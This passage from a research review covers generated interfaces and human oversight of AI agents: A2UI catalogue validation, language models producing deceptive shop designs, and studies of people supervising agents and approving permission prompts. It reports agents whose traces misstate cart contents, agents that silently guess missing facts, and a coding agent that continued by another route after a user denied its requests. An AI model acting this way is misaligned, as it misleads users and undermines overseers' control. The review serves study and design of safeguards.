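That last remark was about an imagined phone, since everyone used the systems in a single session. Participants described DuetUI as stable but were still fairly unsure what it would do. On a five-point scale, they rated the predictability of its AI 3.08, which is barely above the middle of the scale and well below their overall satisfaction with the AI, 3.84. The other system, Google's Stitch, scored 2.69 for predictability, a statistically significant difference.

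### One-off tasks and daily work

A new layout does little harm when someone does a task only once. *TaskLens* (2025) describes a system that generates simplified interfaces for Blender, a complex 3D graphics program, with tools selected for the user's task. Beginners performed significantly better with these interfaces than with Blender's standard one. These beginners resemble the first-time user in the table. An animator who has used Blender for ten years would have much more to lose from the same change.

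Some tasks fall in between, because they can each require a dozen screens. In *Maru*, Kim, Yi and colleagues (2026) studied 12 people doing tasks of this kind, such as comparing apartments. Their system, Maru, records how the user groups the apartments, what they rank first, and what they mean by "affordable". It then applies these rules to every new screen, even if the layout changes from a map to a table. People approved of 74% of the generated screens early in a session and 61% later. With a version that carried nothing over, approval fell from 71% to 33%.

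This is the clearest evidence that losing a familiar structure bothers users of generated interfaces, although it comes from a small study that measured approval and not speed. The study doesn't support keeping everything fixed, because approval of Maru's screens also fell when people moved to a different part of the task and old rules no longer fitted. It is probably best if users can tell which parts will stay. Of the rules that users created, 97% came from their ordinary requests and clicks, so they did not have to customise a menu as a separate task, as Findlater and McGrenere's students did.

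Daily work is harder to study. *You Cannot Optimize What You Cannot Measure* (2026), a paper on interfaces for people who are multitasking, notes that very few studies in its field go beyond one session, and warns that an interface that works well at minute ten may be unpleasant by day three. *Elicitive User Interfaces* (Kim, Xia and colleagues, 2026) followed three people through six or seven sessions over three to four days. Its system asks users what they want while it builds a page, for example by showing a rough sketch first. The participants soon settled on how they liked it to ask. But they chose a different task each time, such as a pastry curriculum or a projection of the bond market, so they never had to relearn a page they already knew.

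In an earlier part of the same research, 12 people used the system for three sessions each and showed little sign of wanting the same layout from one session to the next. One chose a weekly calendar for one page and a list of badges for the following one. This is weak evidence against keeping layouts stable, because the tasks differed so much that only six pairs of choices in the whole study were comparable. People can reasonably want a calendar for planning and a list for reading, and still want the calendar to look the same each day.

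Kim and colleagues also interviewed ten people about generated pages and found that the fear of losing a layout can stop users from improving it. One had asked a system to add something to an interface, received a rebuilt one, and concluded that editing was not available. Another avoided small requests because the system might "change the design of everything". A practised user who tolerates a minor flaw for this reason is behaving sensibly, because asking for a fix could mean losing the layout they know.

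### Shop pages rewritten for screen readers

Some fixed layouts are so bad that their users have little to lose if the layout changes. *Generative UI as an Accessibility Bridge* (Ryskeldiev, 2026) reports on 15 people who shop online with screen readers, programs that read a page aloud. Shops often place headings for visual effect, which makes their pages hard to navigate by ear. One participant said the only way through Amazon was to step down the page item by item. A browser extension used GPT-4o to rewrite product pages as plain text in a sensible order. Participants rated the rewritten version of one shop 5.0 out of 5 for overall experience, against 3.14 for the original, and the median task time fell from about 130 seconds to about 25.

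That is a far larger gain than any adaptive menu produced. But the extension took one to five minutes to rewrite a page, so on a first visit the wait could easily exceed the 105 seconds saved. Ryskeldiev suggests storing pages, or rewriting them only on the first visit. Storing them would also let a returning shopper find the same layout, which matters especially to someone who cannot glance over a page to see what has moved.

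All the participants preferred the rewritten page once they knew that software had generated it, but some asked how to go back to the original, how to know what had changed, and whether anyone was tracking their choices. They had good reason to ask, because on one Amazon page the model had dropped a link to an extended warranty, and a shopper who heard only the new version would have had no reason to look for it. The extension's pages scored an average of 96.3% on an automatic measure of how closely they matched the meaning of the originals, but a page can score that well with an important link missing.

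Ryskeldiev writes that designers have yet to work out how to summarise changes and how to let users switch back to the original page. The switch looks easier, and it would give practised users the familiar route that made the random toolbar harmless in 2008. A summary is less dependable if the model that rewrote the page also writes the summary, because a model that drops a link may also fail to report that it is missing. An ordinary program could compare the original and rewritten pages and list every missing link or price, although it could not judge whether a reworded description kept its meaning.

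## A2UI, which limits an agent to approved components

Code that a model has just written is hard for any program to judge. Google designed A2UI (Agent-to-User Interface) to avoid this problem. The agent sends a description of the screen instead of code, and the application checks the description against its catalogue of approved components before drawing the screen with its own buttons and text fields. This excludes many broken or hostile screens, but a screen that follows every rule of the format can still mislead the user.

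### Why the agent sends data

Google made A2UI public on 15 December 2025. Google's *Introducing A2UI* (2025) uses a restaurant booking as its example. In a text conversation, the agent asks for the day, then for the time, then reports that 7 pm is full and lists seven other times. A small form with a date picker, a time selector and a button would replace this exchange with one step.

An agent built into the application could draw that form directly. But the agent that knows which tables are free may run on another company's server, and running code from there would be risky. Developers used to run such code in an isolated frame, but Google considers this method cumbersome and the result often visibly out of place.

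A2UI's basic catalogue has 18 components, including text, images, buttons, checkboxes, sliders and date pickers. Most companies will probably write their own catalogues to match their other software. A company can also register any component it already has, including frames that hold older web content, so the safety of a catalogue depends on which components the company puts in it.

### From the agent to the screen and back

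In A2UI's current *v1.0 Protocol Specification* (2025), the agent first asks the application to create an empty area called a surface. It then sends a list of components, each with an ID, a type and properties. A card lists the IDs of the parts inside it, so the parts can arrive in any order and the application can start drawing before it has all of them. The agent can send values such as a name or a price separately, so it can update a price without resending the whole layout.

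Software checks each message against the catalogue. If a message fails, the model receives an error that identifies the faulty field, and it can try again. Google's developer kit also automatically repairs some faults in the model's output.

While the user types or ticks boxes, the application updates its own copy of the values and sends nothing. Pressing a button normally sends the agent an "action", a message with the action's name, the button's ID, the time and any values specified in the button's description. The agent can also arrange to receive every value on the surface with each message. In that case, someone who enters a phone number, changes their mind and presses "Cancel" may send the number anyway.

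The agent can also refer to functions by name, such as one that checks whether an email address is valid, and the application runs its own version of them. Some functions run only when the user clicks something. For example, an agent cannot open a web page by itself, but it can display a button that opens one.

### Who has adopted it

Motwani (2026) announced the first stable version of A2UI in *A2UI 1.0* on 11 November 2026 and named Atlassian, Alation, Bloomberg and ByteDance among the companies building with it. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 describes some of their plans in *谷歌AI新协议正式发布，字节跳动已提前布局* (2026). Atlassian is adding A2UI to Jira, its software for tracking a team's work, so an agent can ask for a missing detail or a decision through a card inside the task. Alation uses it for feeds of charts, which can also appear inside a conversation with Claude. Each chart can show the database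 query and the data behind it, so a user who can read the query can check the figure.

Much of this software still uses older versions of A2UI. Google's own Gemini Enterprise, a product for building company agents, supported version 0.9.1 at the time of the announcement, and ByteDance's software supported 0.9.

Most of these uses are occasional questions and decisions, and Neely (2026), in *When the agent draws the screen*, expects generated screens to succeed there. For work that people do all day, Neely argues that a screen they have already learned is faster, which agrees with the experiments on adaptive menus. Neely also expects the value of business software to move from its familiar screens to the data, the rules and "the integrity of the action underneath", though an approved catalogue does little to protect the integrity of the action.

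### MCP Apps, which show a tool's own page

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard way to connect AI models to tools and data. MCP Apps extend it so that a tool can supply its own interface. This is typically a ready-made web page, which the application displays in a sandbox that isolates the page's code from everything around it. For example, a hotel company would write its booking page once, and an AI assistant would show that page inside the conversation.

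An MCP App keeps some of the protection of ordinary software, since the hotel can test one page and show it to everybody. A2UI's screens have the advantage of matching the rest of the application, inheriting its accessibility features, and arriving as messages that other software can read. Google, which makes A2UI, calls the page in an MCP App "an opaque payload", a fair description despite Google's interest in the comparison. The sandbox around that page also doesn't stop it from misleading users.

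Developers can combine A2UI with MCP Apps, since some of the software that draws A2UI screens also works inside MCP Apps. In an example from Oracle, one service reaches users through both, and its database holds the authoritative inventory, transaction and audit records whichever screen they see.

### A hotel card that passes every check

Suppose a traveller asks an assistant for a hotel, and the hotel's agent replies with a card. In simplified form, the message contains the following:

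| Component | What the traveller sees | What the message specifies |
|---|---|---|
| Text | "$420 for three nights" | The same words |
| Checkbox | "Travel insurance, $27", already ticked | A label, and a starting value of "true" |
| Button | "Hold room" | A label, and an action called "book_nonrefundable" that returns the room number and the insurance choice |

The traveller wants to ask a friend before deciding, so they press "Hold room". The application sends the action to the hotel's agent, which books the room and charges a non-refundable $447. All three components are in the catalogue and every property has the right form, so the application has worked as Google designed it to.

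A2UI does catch other faults that could have been in this card:

| Fault | Result of the check |
|---|---|
| A countdown timer that is not in the catalogue | Fails, because the application has no such component |
| The price as the number 420 where the component needs text | Fails, and the error identifies the field |
| A button inside a component that may not contain buttons | Fails, if the catalogue has a rule about it |
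| "Hold room" on a button that books the room | Passes |
| Insurance ticked in advance | Passes |
| No mention that the booking is non-refundable | Passes |
| A screen reader announces "Hold room" while the button shows "Book now" | Passes |

The last fault is possible because an agent can give a button a separate label that screen readers speak instead of the visible one. This is useful when the visible label is just an icon, but a sighted colleague looking at the same card might not notice the problem.

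A validator checks each field against the rules for that field. The label and the action are separate fields, and "Hold room" is a valid label. The validator can't find the fault because the message doesn't include what the hotel's server does after it receives the action.

The agent may also write a sentence describing the click, which the application sends back with the action. If the agent writes "Asked to hold room 204" for a button that buys the room, a log of these messages would record that sentence alongside the correct time and button when the traveller clicks. The sentence is weak evidence for anyone who later investigates the charge, because the agent wrote it before the traveller clicked.

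The application also draws the card in its own style, which Google counts as an advantage because the agent's output will "always feel native to your app". A traveller may therefore trust the hotel's offer as much as they trust the assistant, whereas a frame that looked out of place would have suggested that somebody else had written the offer.

The specification's own sample, a contact form for a customer called John Doe, contains similar faults, presumably by accident. The "Subscribe to our newsletter" box is already ticked. The button is labelled "Send Message", but the form has no field for a message. When John presses it, the agent receives the form's ID, a fixed date and the newsletter choice. If he has corrected his phone number, the agent doesn't receive the correction, because the button's description doesn't include the phone number in the data to be sent. A short technical example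 need not be a finished product, but these are silent defects in a form that people who know the format well wrote as a model for others.

An application can prevent the hotel fault by making its catalogue stricter. It could replace the general button with a "book room" component that takes only a room number from the agent, gets the price and refund terms from the booking system, and sets its own label. The agent could then no longer call a booking a hold. Payment protocols for agents use confirmation screens for a related purpose. Stricter components are less flexible because somebody has to design one for every consequential action, but the trade-off seems worthwhile for a button that spends $447. The resulting screen resembles the "static" generation that Google Cloud rates best for security.

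### Deceptive designs in shop components

The hotel card is an invented example, and an honest agent might never produce it. *Deception at Scale* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) measured how often language models produce deceptive designs without being asked. These designs, also called dark patterns, are interface features that steer people towards choices they would not otherwise make.

The researchers had four models write 15 kinds of shop component, such as shopping carts, deal banners and forms for cancelling a membership. The models were Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1, Grok 3 Beta and DeepSeek-V3, which date from early 2025 and are now outdated. One version of the prompt gave no goal, another listed nine business goals, including "Maximize sales and revenue", and a third listed seven principles of usability. Each model wrote each kind of component six times with each prompt, for a total of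 1,080 components. The models also had to explain their design choices. The researchers counted a design as deceptive only if at least two trained annotators agreed that it was.

Of the 1,080 components, 55.8% contained at least one deceptive design and 30.6% contained two or more. The share with at least one was 52.5% with no stated goal and 68.3% with the business goals. Usability principles lowered it to 46.7%, but the reduction was not statistically significant. DeepSeek-V3 had the lowest rate, 46.3%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest, 60.7%.

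The type of component mattered much more than the model. All 72 deal banners contained a deceptive design, as did 95.8% of membership sign-up forms and 81.9% of cancellation forms, compared with 5.6% of search panels. Some cancellation forms let users pause a membership but not end it.

The most common kind was interface interference (63.2% of all instances), which uses the presentation of a screen to push people towards one choice. It includes emotive colours (226 instances) and missing information (114), such as a sign-up form that collects an email address with no explanation of how the company will use it. Forced action, such as a sign-in window with no way to close it, made up about 16% of instances, and social engineering, which works through guilt, urgency or social pressure, made up 14%.

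Designs made by people had a very different mix. In an earlier survey of about 11,000 shopping websites, social engineering made up 91.0% of the deceptive designs and interface interference 5.6%. These figures compare kinds of deceptive design, not how often they occur, so they do not show that models produce deceptive designs more often than people do. Part of the difference also comes from the method, because the survey covered whole websites, where a claim that other customers are buying a product fits more naturally than in an isolated component.

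The overall rate depends on a broad definition of deception. Emotive colours make up about a fifth of the instances, and many people would not call a red "Buy" button deceptive. The annotators also used the models' explanations, so a colour could count as deceptive because the model wrote that it would create urgency. The prompt asked for components that closely resembled a real shop's, and real shops use many of these tricks. Even so, a sign-in window that users cannot close is a clear fault, and the prompt did not ask for one.

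A2UI would have prevented some of these designs. The application chooses the colours, so an agent cannot make a button red to create urgency, but it can still make "Accept" a prominent button and "Decline" a plain one. A2UI does much less to prevent missing information, guilt-inducing text or a form with no exit, because an agent can produce these with approved components or by leaving a component out.

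Better instructions may help a little. In a follow-up, Chen, Shen and colleagues had two of the models write 216 more components with three new prompts. The best prompt listed 12 human values, including informed consent and the protection of users' economic interests. With it, the share of components with deceptive designs fell from 54.2% to 38.9%, but the differences among the prompts were not statistically significant. The whole drop came from Gemini, which went from 22 deceptive components to 11, while DeepSeek stayed at 17. A developer could add those values to the design rules in an A2UI catalogue, which guide the model, but should not rely on them alone.

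No one appears to have repeated this audit with models from 2026, which may do considerably better or may be more skilled at selling. The result from the business prompt is more worrying, because a shop that installs an agent will almost certainly tell it to increase sales. The same designs can also mislead agents that shop on a user's behalf.

### Designers who cannot see every screen

In a conventional company, a designer would review the hotel card before release and might object to the ticked box, but nobody can review every generated interface. *GUIDE* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) starts from this problem and adds that approved components do not solve it, because a model can combine them in ways that don't fit the rest of the application.

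The tool, GUIDE, works inside the design program Figma. A designer describes a screen, picks the best of eight candidates and corrects it by hand. GUIDE then uses the correction to revise the written design guidelines that the model follows, adds the finished screen to its examples, and adjusts a program that scores how well later screens match the designer's intentions. For actual users, the system generates eight versions of a screen and shows the one with the highest score.

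Twelve practitioners with 1.5 to 6 years of experience each tried it on two apps, making four screens per app. They then compared screens from their adjusted system with screens from the original, without knowing which was which. They preferred the adjusted system in 61.5% of 239 comparisons, a modest improvement given that they had corrected the model themselves.

The comparison was about whether a screen fitted the app's design, so a card with the right fonts but a false label would do well. Some participants considered usability when choosing among candidates, but the study did not test whether they would notice a misleading control.

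Two participants who began with the same two example screens also ended up with noticeably different systems, one with a lighter theme and the other with a dark green header. Differences in taste like these are harmless, but a company whose designers disagree about ticked insurance boxes would need a written rule.

Reviewing samples is also a weak way to find rare faults. With eight candidates for each of four screens, a designer sees 32 candidates per app. If one screen in a hundred has a misleading default, and the faults occur independently, the chance that none of the 32 has one is 0.99³², or about 72%. The designer would probably approve the system, and a million generated screens would then include about 10,000 with the fault.

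Kim and colleagues, whose system asked users what they wanted while it built a page, suspect that designers will move from drawing screens to instructing the systems that draw them. That seems likely, and it would give designers influence over far more screens than they could draw. But if designers instruct a model to avoid misleading defaults, someone still has to count how often it produces them anyway.

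### Automatic warnings and human review

In *Human Oversight-by-Design for Accessible Generative IUIs*, Jerry, Moreno and Martínez (2026) propose focusing human attention on the riskiest screens. Their example is a system that turns a doctor's notes into plain-language medication instructions, including for people with cognitive disabilities or low vision.

Before a patient sees the instructions, programs check how readable they are, how closely they match the meaning of the source, and whether the facts agree with it. A person must review the text before release if a score falls below its threshold, a safety warning is missing, or the text contradicts the recorded dose, timing or method of taking the medicine. The reviewer can edit, approve or reject the text and must record the reasons. Other staff watch the totals over time, because a rising number of mismatches may mean that the model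 or the thresholds need attention.

Jerry and colleagues treat the scores as warnings and leave the judgment to people. The missing warranty link on the rewritten Amazon page showed why this is wise. A separate check for missing safety warnings protects against that kind of error better than an overall score does.

The researchers have built the process but report no user study, so nobody yet knows how often it would catch a dangerous instruction or how many harmless ones it would send to reviewers. The second number matters almost as much, because reviewers who see mostly false alarms could develop approval fatigue too.

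The time a review takes is a further obstacle outside medicine. A patient can usually wait a few minutes for instructions, but a traveller's hotel card has to appear during the conversation. An application would probably have to replace a suspicious card with a fixed template instead of waiting for a reviewer.

Checking a card against recorded facts should work for hotels too. The clinic can check the dose because it already stores the correct one as structured data, and a hotel's booking system stores the refund terms in much the same way. A program could compare the card with those terms and reject the card if it leaves them out.

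## Two experiments on watching an agent work

Most tasks that people give to agents can't be checked against a database of right answers, as a hotel's refund terms can, so the user has to catch the agent's mistakes. Researchers have tested how well people do this, both when the agent makes unintentional errors and when it uses websites designed to mislead it.

### What a Magentic-UI user sees

Magentic-UI is a research system from Microsoft whose agent works in a web browser while the user watches. The agent first proposes a plan, which the user can edit. As it works, one part of the screen shows a trace of its steps, which describes each action in text and summarises groups of actions. Another part shows the live browser and keeps screenshots of earlier pages. Users can take over the browser at any point, and the agent must get their approval before it does anything irreversible.

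*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of this system, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. All the participants had some experience with agents, so they were probably better supervisors than most people.

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at the same time. Participants and the agent together failed 1 of 9 attempts at adding a pizza to a restaurant cart, 5 of 10 at collecting tuna appetizer recipes from a website, and 10 of 12 at working out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. These counts leave out attempts that ran out of time or hit technical problems. The researchers graded leniently, accepting the agent's default choices unless the participant had asked for something else.

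The one pizza failure involved a participant who had added garlic puffs and fries to the order. According to the trace, the agent had put three items in the cart. The participant believed this, but the cart held only two. A glance at the cart would have revealed the missing item, but nothing had prompted the participant to doubt the trace.

In most of the recipe failures, the agent did not scroll down to the site's appetizer section. The errors in the aquarium task were harder to notice. In six attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, whose residents pay a different price. Only two participants noticed that assumption, one because Magentic-UI asked about it and one because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

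Most participants did not want to watch the agent continuously because it was slow. They preferred to do something else and come back later, but then they found the trace long and repetitive. One participant saw that the agent was not using the official website and decided to trust it anyway.

### Three shorter versions of the trace

For the second study, the researchers designed three summaries of the trace. A flowchart showed the main steps in order. A "citation" version explained the answer in a short text with links to screenshots. A "specification" listed what had to be true for the answer to be right, along with the assumptions the agent had made, for example that a family buying a museum membership would bring no guests. Twelve people, eight of them from the first study, then judged whether answers from completed tasks were correct.

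| Summary | Wrong answers caught | All answers judged correctly | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 57% | 390 seconds |
| Citation | 52% | 63% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 77% | 525 seconds |

Each summary came with its own three tasks, so some of these differences may be due to the tasks. The participants' written reasons are more informative. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable. One wrote, "I think I could follow a similar process as it did". A flowchart encourages this mistake because it shows which steps the agent took but not how well it carried them out. For example, "Find the youth price, then multiply by four" looks equally sensible whether the agent found the price or guessed it.

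### The final interface

The third study tested a new interface that linked the specification to the full trace. Each requirement had a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and clicking its icons took the user to the relevant text or screenshot. Twelve new participants judged four answers with the original interface and four with the new one. Half of the answers were wrong.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report the results as Hedges' *g*, which expresses the difference between two averages in units of the typical spread of the data:

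*g* = *J* × (new average − old average) / *s*

Here *s* is the standard deviation of the two sets of results combined, and *J* is a number slightly below 1 that corrects for small samples. When participants caught an error, they took 230 seconds on average with the new interface and 271 with the old one. This 41-second difference is about two-thirds of the standard deviation, which was about 62 seconds, and applying *J* gives −0.65. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. For results covering all answers, the researchers used a version of this measure that pairs each person's results.

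| | Old interface | New interface | Hedges' *g* | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time, when people caught an error | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Time, all answers | 233 s | 221 s | −0.29 | −1.95 to 1.26 |
| Answers judged correctly | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Confidence, when people missed an error (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

With only 12 participants, the study's estimates are imprecise. The interval for accuracy runs from a medium-sized harm to a large benefit, so the study cannot rule out that the new interface helps a great deal. Even the gain in speed could be due to chance.

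Participants made 48 judgments with each interface, and got 35 right with the old one and 37 with the new one. The published averages imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface, so the new design did not help them catch more errors in this sample. The two extra correct judgments came from accepting right answers. Participants rejected two of these with the old interface and none with the new one.

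The increase in confidence is the only result in the table whose interval excludes zero, and it barely does. The calculation also treats the 22 missed errors as if they came from 22 different people, so the true uncertainty is probably larger. The result is only tentative evidence of a risk, but it has a plausible explanation. The researchers prepared the ticks and crosses by hand from the agent's reasoning. If the trace wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the new interface showed a green tick beside it, so the pizza customer would have seen a tick next to the missing item.

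Participants could also use the web freely, and many checked the answer by doing the task themselves. This probably made both interfaces look better than they would in daily life, where few people would repeat a task they had just delegated.

### Finding a fact and noticing an error

*AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) reports a more encouraging result. The AgentGUI system shows long-running agents as workers in a pixel-art office and sorts each agent's trace into separate views, such as a timeline and a list of files. Eight people answered 14 or 15 questions about each of two traces, using AgentGUI for one and an existing viewer for the other. With AgentGUI, they got 93% right instead of 80% and took 90 seconds per question instead of 145. One person scored only 50% with the existing viewer, and without that person the average for that viewer would have been about 84%.

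This is good evidence that a better layout helps people look things up, although the sample is even smaller than Magentic-UI's. But the quiz directed participants to the relevant information. Someone who has to answer "How many items are in the cart?" will count them, whereas the pizza customer had no such question in mind. AgentGUI makes it easier to investigate a suspicion, but the Magentic-UI participants failed mainly because they didn't suspect anything.

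### Agents on deceptive websites

An honest website gives a supervisor some help by showing the true price or the true contents of the cart. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) instead built 16 websites that each contained a different deceptive design, modelled on popular shopping, video and social media sites. They first tested six agents on these sites without a human supervisor.

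Four of the agents were general language models connected to a browser. None of them unticked a box that shared the user's information, although two had noticed it. One of those two, Claude 3.7, also saw a duplicate item in its shopping cart and went to the checkout anyway. The researchers attribute this to agents prioritising finishing the task. An agent may recognise a problem but not fix it if that takes an extra step.

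Twenty-two people then did eight of the tasks themselves and supervised OpenAI's Operator on the other eight. Operator, an agent from 2025, had done best of the six. The researchers showed recordings of its work to avoid long waits. Letting the recording play counted as approval, and skipping the task as disagreement. Averaged over the 16 designs, people avoided the deception 72% of the time when working alone and 85% when supervising Operator.

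| Deceptive design | Avoided when working alone | Avoided when supervising Operator |
|---|---|---|
| Option selected in advance | 33.3% | 80.0% |
| Confusingly worded question | 45.5% | 81.8% |
| Extra item slipped into the cart | 70.0% | 100.0% |
| Forced disclosure of personal data | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| Important information disguised | 20.0% | 33.3% |
| Registration that only looks compulsory | 40.0% | 25.0% |

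Tang and colleagues write that people were less likely to be deceived in 14 of the 16 tasks. Four of those 14 were ties at 100%, so supervised runs did better on ten tasks and worse on two. Each percentage comes from only 10 to 12 people; the drop on registration, for example, is from 4 of 10 to 3 of 12.

Supervision may also account for less of the improvement than these figures suggest, because they compare people working alone with people supervising a careful agent. Working alone, Operator had avoided 11 of the designs and stopped to ask its user about the other five. In the supervised runs, people avoided those 11 designs about 98% of the time and the other five 54% of the time. Almost all the failures therefore came in the tasks where the agent had left the decision to a person. Human caution did contribute to the gain, since participants often stopped a task when Operator did something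 unexpected, such as accepting terms and conditions without scrolling through them.

The problems with supervising appeared mostly in the interviews. Participants tended to look only at what the agent had selected. One accepted Operator's choice of trash bags, then went back to the website and decided they might be too small. In 66% of answers after supervised tasks, participants reported noticing no deceptive design, compared with 59% after tasks they did alone. The difference is small, but participants were not more alert when supervising. Eight said they missed actions because they were switching between the agent's written plan and the moving browser. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had done something.

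Participants were happy to let an agent fill in forms, but they disliked it choosing between products without asking. One participant wanted to see the top three options and choose for themselves. The recordings may have made this loss of control feel worse, because participants could stop Operator but not correct it.

### The same blind spots

A supervisor is most useful when they notice what the agent misses. In *SusBench*, Guo, Wolfe and colleagues (2026) found that people and agents mostly miss the same things. The researchers inserted deceptive designs into 55 real websites, including Amazon and Starbucks, and wrote 313 tasks in which users would encounter them. Of the 29 people who tried some of these tasks, 25 believed the designs were part of the original websites. The five agents ran on 2025 models, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, and newer models may do better.

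People avoided 67.5% of the deceptive designs, and the agents avoided between 62.4% and 68.3%. Both groups easily resisted obvious pressure, such as a "No" button with a guilt-inducing label. Across people and agents, the avoidance rate was only 45% for trick wording, 29% for preselected options and 11% for hidden information. The last figure reflects a strict test, which counted anyone who never clicked on a line to reveal an extra fee as having failed. People avoided preselected options 44% of the time and the best agent 37%, so both the traveller and the traveller's agent are likely to leave the insurance box on the hotel card ticked.

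Some weaknesses depended on how an agent reads a page. Two agents saw only screenshots, and they avoided pop-up advertisements just 65.5% of the time because the button for closing them could be hard to see. The other three also read the page's code, which includes the button, and avoided pop-ups at least 93% of the time. But the software that prepared pages for these three sometimes separated a button from its surroundings and dropped the small word "Advertisement" above it, so they fell for disguised advertisements more often than the screenshot-only agents. A supervisor would have to know how an agent reads pages to know which mistakes to look for.

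### Whether people read approval prompts

The five designs where Operator stopped to ask show how approval prompts can fail. Much of the other evidence comes from programmers, who see far more prompts than most people because coding agents ask before running commands or changing files.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. Of these, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve them by default. A third had become less careful over time. Most (76.6%) pay more attention to requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, which is a reasonable way to use limited attention if the request makes the danger clear.

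These are self-reports, and usage data look worse. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts switched off. The high approval rate does not prove carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of prompts if 97% of the commands were harmless.

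Anthropic therefore also ran a test with known dangers. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which is consistent with approval fatigue. Anthropic's automatic reviewer, a model that checks each action, blocked 89% of the same commands.

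Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was making the automatic reviewer the default, so it had an interest in the result. The testers were also not working on their own projects and had nothing at stake. But neither fact seems likely to explain most of the gap between 13.6% and 89%. Approval fatigue now looks like a measured problem for coding agents. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it would extend automatic review to most of its Claude apps.

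People outside the software industry did better in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). Each of the 113 participants supervised a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of those overreaching actions.

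Two features of the test probably helped them. The prompts described actions in plain language, such as "Add $12 travel insurance", which is easier to judge than a line of code. More than a third of the prompts were also for actions the user had not requested. Real agents presumably overstep much less often, which could make users more complacent.

A second group in Yan's experiment first set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. They blocked only 39.6% of the unrequested actions, although the rules should have given them more protection with fewer interruptions. They had chosen "ask" for 81% of their rules, which sent most decisions back to approval prompts, and they then approved 66.8% of the unrequested actions that reached them, compared with 40.3% for people without rules.

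Selection explains part of that gap, because participants who had chosen "never" did not see the prompts they would have refused. Yan also recruited some of the rule-setting group later, without random assignment. But selection among the prompts cannot explain why the rule-setting group blocked fewer actions overall. Perhaps people who had just written rules assumed that any request their rules let through must be acceptable. The experiment did not test that explanation, which is worth testing before more products offer such settings.

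Refusing a prompt does not always stop the agent either. One programmer interviewed by Salerno and colleagues had turned down several requests from OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. It then stopped asking and continued by another route, and the programmer could not tell whether it was still respecting the refusals. Users often want an agent to look for a permitted alternative, but a "Deny" button does not let them specify whether they mean "do not open this file" or "do not get this information by any means".

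Users seem to take plans much more seriously than individual permission requests. Anthropic reports that they reject 39% of the plans its coding agent proposes, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Many of the plan rejections may be requests for improvement, but they show that people are reading the plans. Users see a plan once, before the work starts, and it concerns choices they understand. Asking them to approve plans and a few expensive or irreversible actions therefore seems a better use of their attention than asking about every step. Approving the plan would not have helped the aquarium visitors, however, because they had already had the chance to edit it, and the agent guessed the youth price while carrying it out.

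## An experiment on catching errors in finished work

Users get one more chance to catch an agent's mistakes when it hands over its finished work. This is easiest to study with programmers, because researchers can plant an error in code and see whether anyone fixes it. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026) tested 36 people this way. One of the researchers was Pattie Maes, who had argued for software agents in the 1997 debate.

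The team first interviewed 12 regular AI users about times when they had accepted its work without checking it closely. Some had done so deliberately, on tasks that did not matter much. Others realised they had done so only later, when something visibly went wrong. One said that finding a citation to a non-existent article "snapped me out of it". The experiment tested which errors people catch when nothing so obvious alerts them.

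### Code that passes its checks

All the participants knew at least basic Python, a programming language. Each did six short tasks, such as adding up a member's charges. The agent wrote its code straight into a file, where participants could read it, edit it, run it on their own examples or ask the agent about it. They also had to run automatic checks on the code and get a pass before moving on.

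The tasks came in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent returned one correct solution, one with a silent defect that passed the checks, and one that visibly failed the checks and came with a comment pointing out the problem. The order differed between participants. Participants saw how their first three solutions had done before starting the second round.

The introductory instructions stated that the checks covered only basic functions and did not guarantee that the code met every requirement. Even so, one participant said of the tests and checks, "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct".

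### Three kinds of oversight

Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish perceived, behavioural and effective oversight. Perceived oversight is how carefully and successfully participants thought they had checked, rated from 1 to 5. Behavioural oversight is what they visibly did, such as reading the code or running extra tests. Effective oversight is finding and fixing the defect. The distinction matters because an employee can feel careful, and a company can have a record of every test they ran, while the defect is still in the code.

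Participants fixed 10 of 36 silent defects in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second, or 39% overall. In 34 of the 43 misses (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5. The results varied enormously between tasks, but confidence hardly did:

| Task | Silent defect | Fixed | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class times | Merges classes that follow directly after one another | 1 of 12 | 4.08 |
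| Attendance | Drops people who attend more than one class | 3 of 12 | 4.08 |
| Equipment | Keeps a machine's first listed status, not its latest | 4 of 12 | 4.00 |
| Waiting list | Keeps a person's first listed request, not their earliest | 5 of 11 | 4.27 |
| Class tags | Treats "HIIT" and "hiit" as different tags | 6 of 12 | 3.83 |
| Billing | Ignores refunds | 9 of 12 | 4.50 |

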